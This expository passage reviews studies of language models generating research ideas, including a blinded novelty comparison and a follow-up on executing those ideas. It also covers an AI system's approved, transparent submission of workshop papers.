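In other experiments, models proposed the ideas. In a 2024 study, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto asked expert reviewers to compare ideas from a language model with ideas from researchers, without knowing which were which. The model's ideas scored higher for novelty, 5.64 against 4.84 on a ten-point scale. But of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic, only about 200 were not near-duplicates of others.

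A good-sounding idea may still be a poor problem to work on, so the same researchers ran a second study in 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and writing it up. When reviewers rated the finished projects, the scores of the model's ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas. The model's ideas lost their lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The models are now old, and newer ones may choose better. The method will remain useful because it shows that judges who see only the statement of a problem can be badly wrong about its value. The same doubt applies to the ratings in most psychological studies of problem finding.

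A few systems have carried out whole projects of their own. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' agreement. The system had produced the ideas, run the experiments and written the text. One paper received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. However, the workshop's theme had narrowed the choice of topic, and people decided which three of the system's papers were worth submitting.
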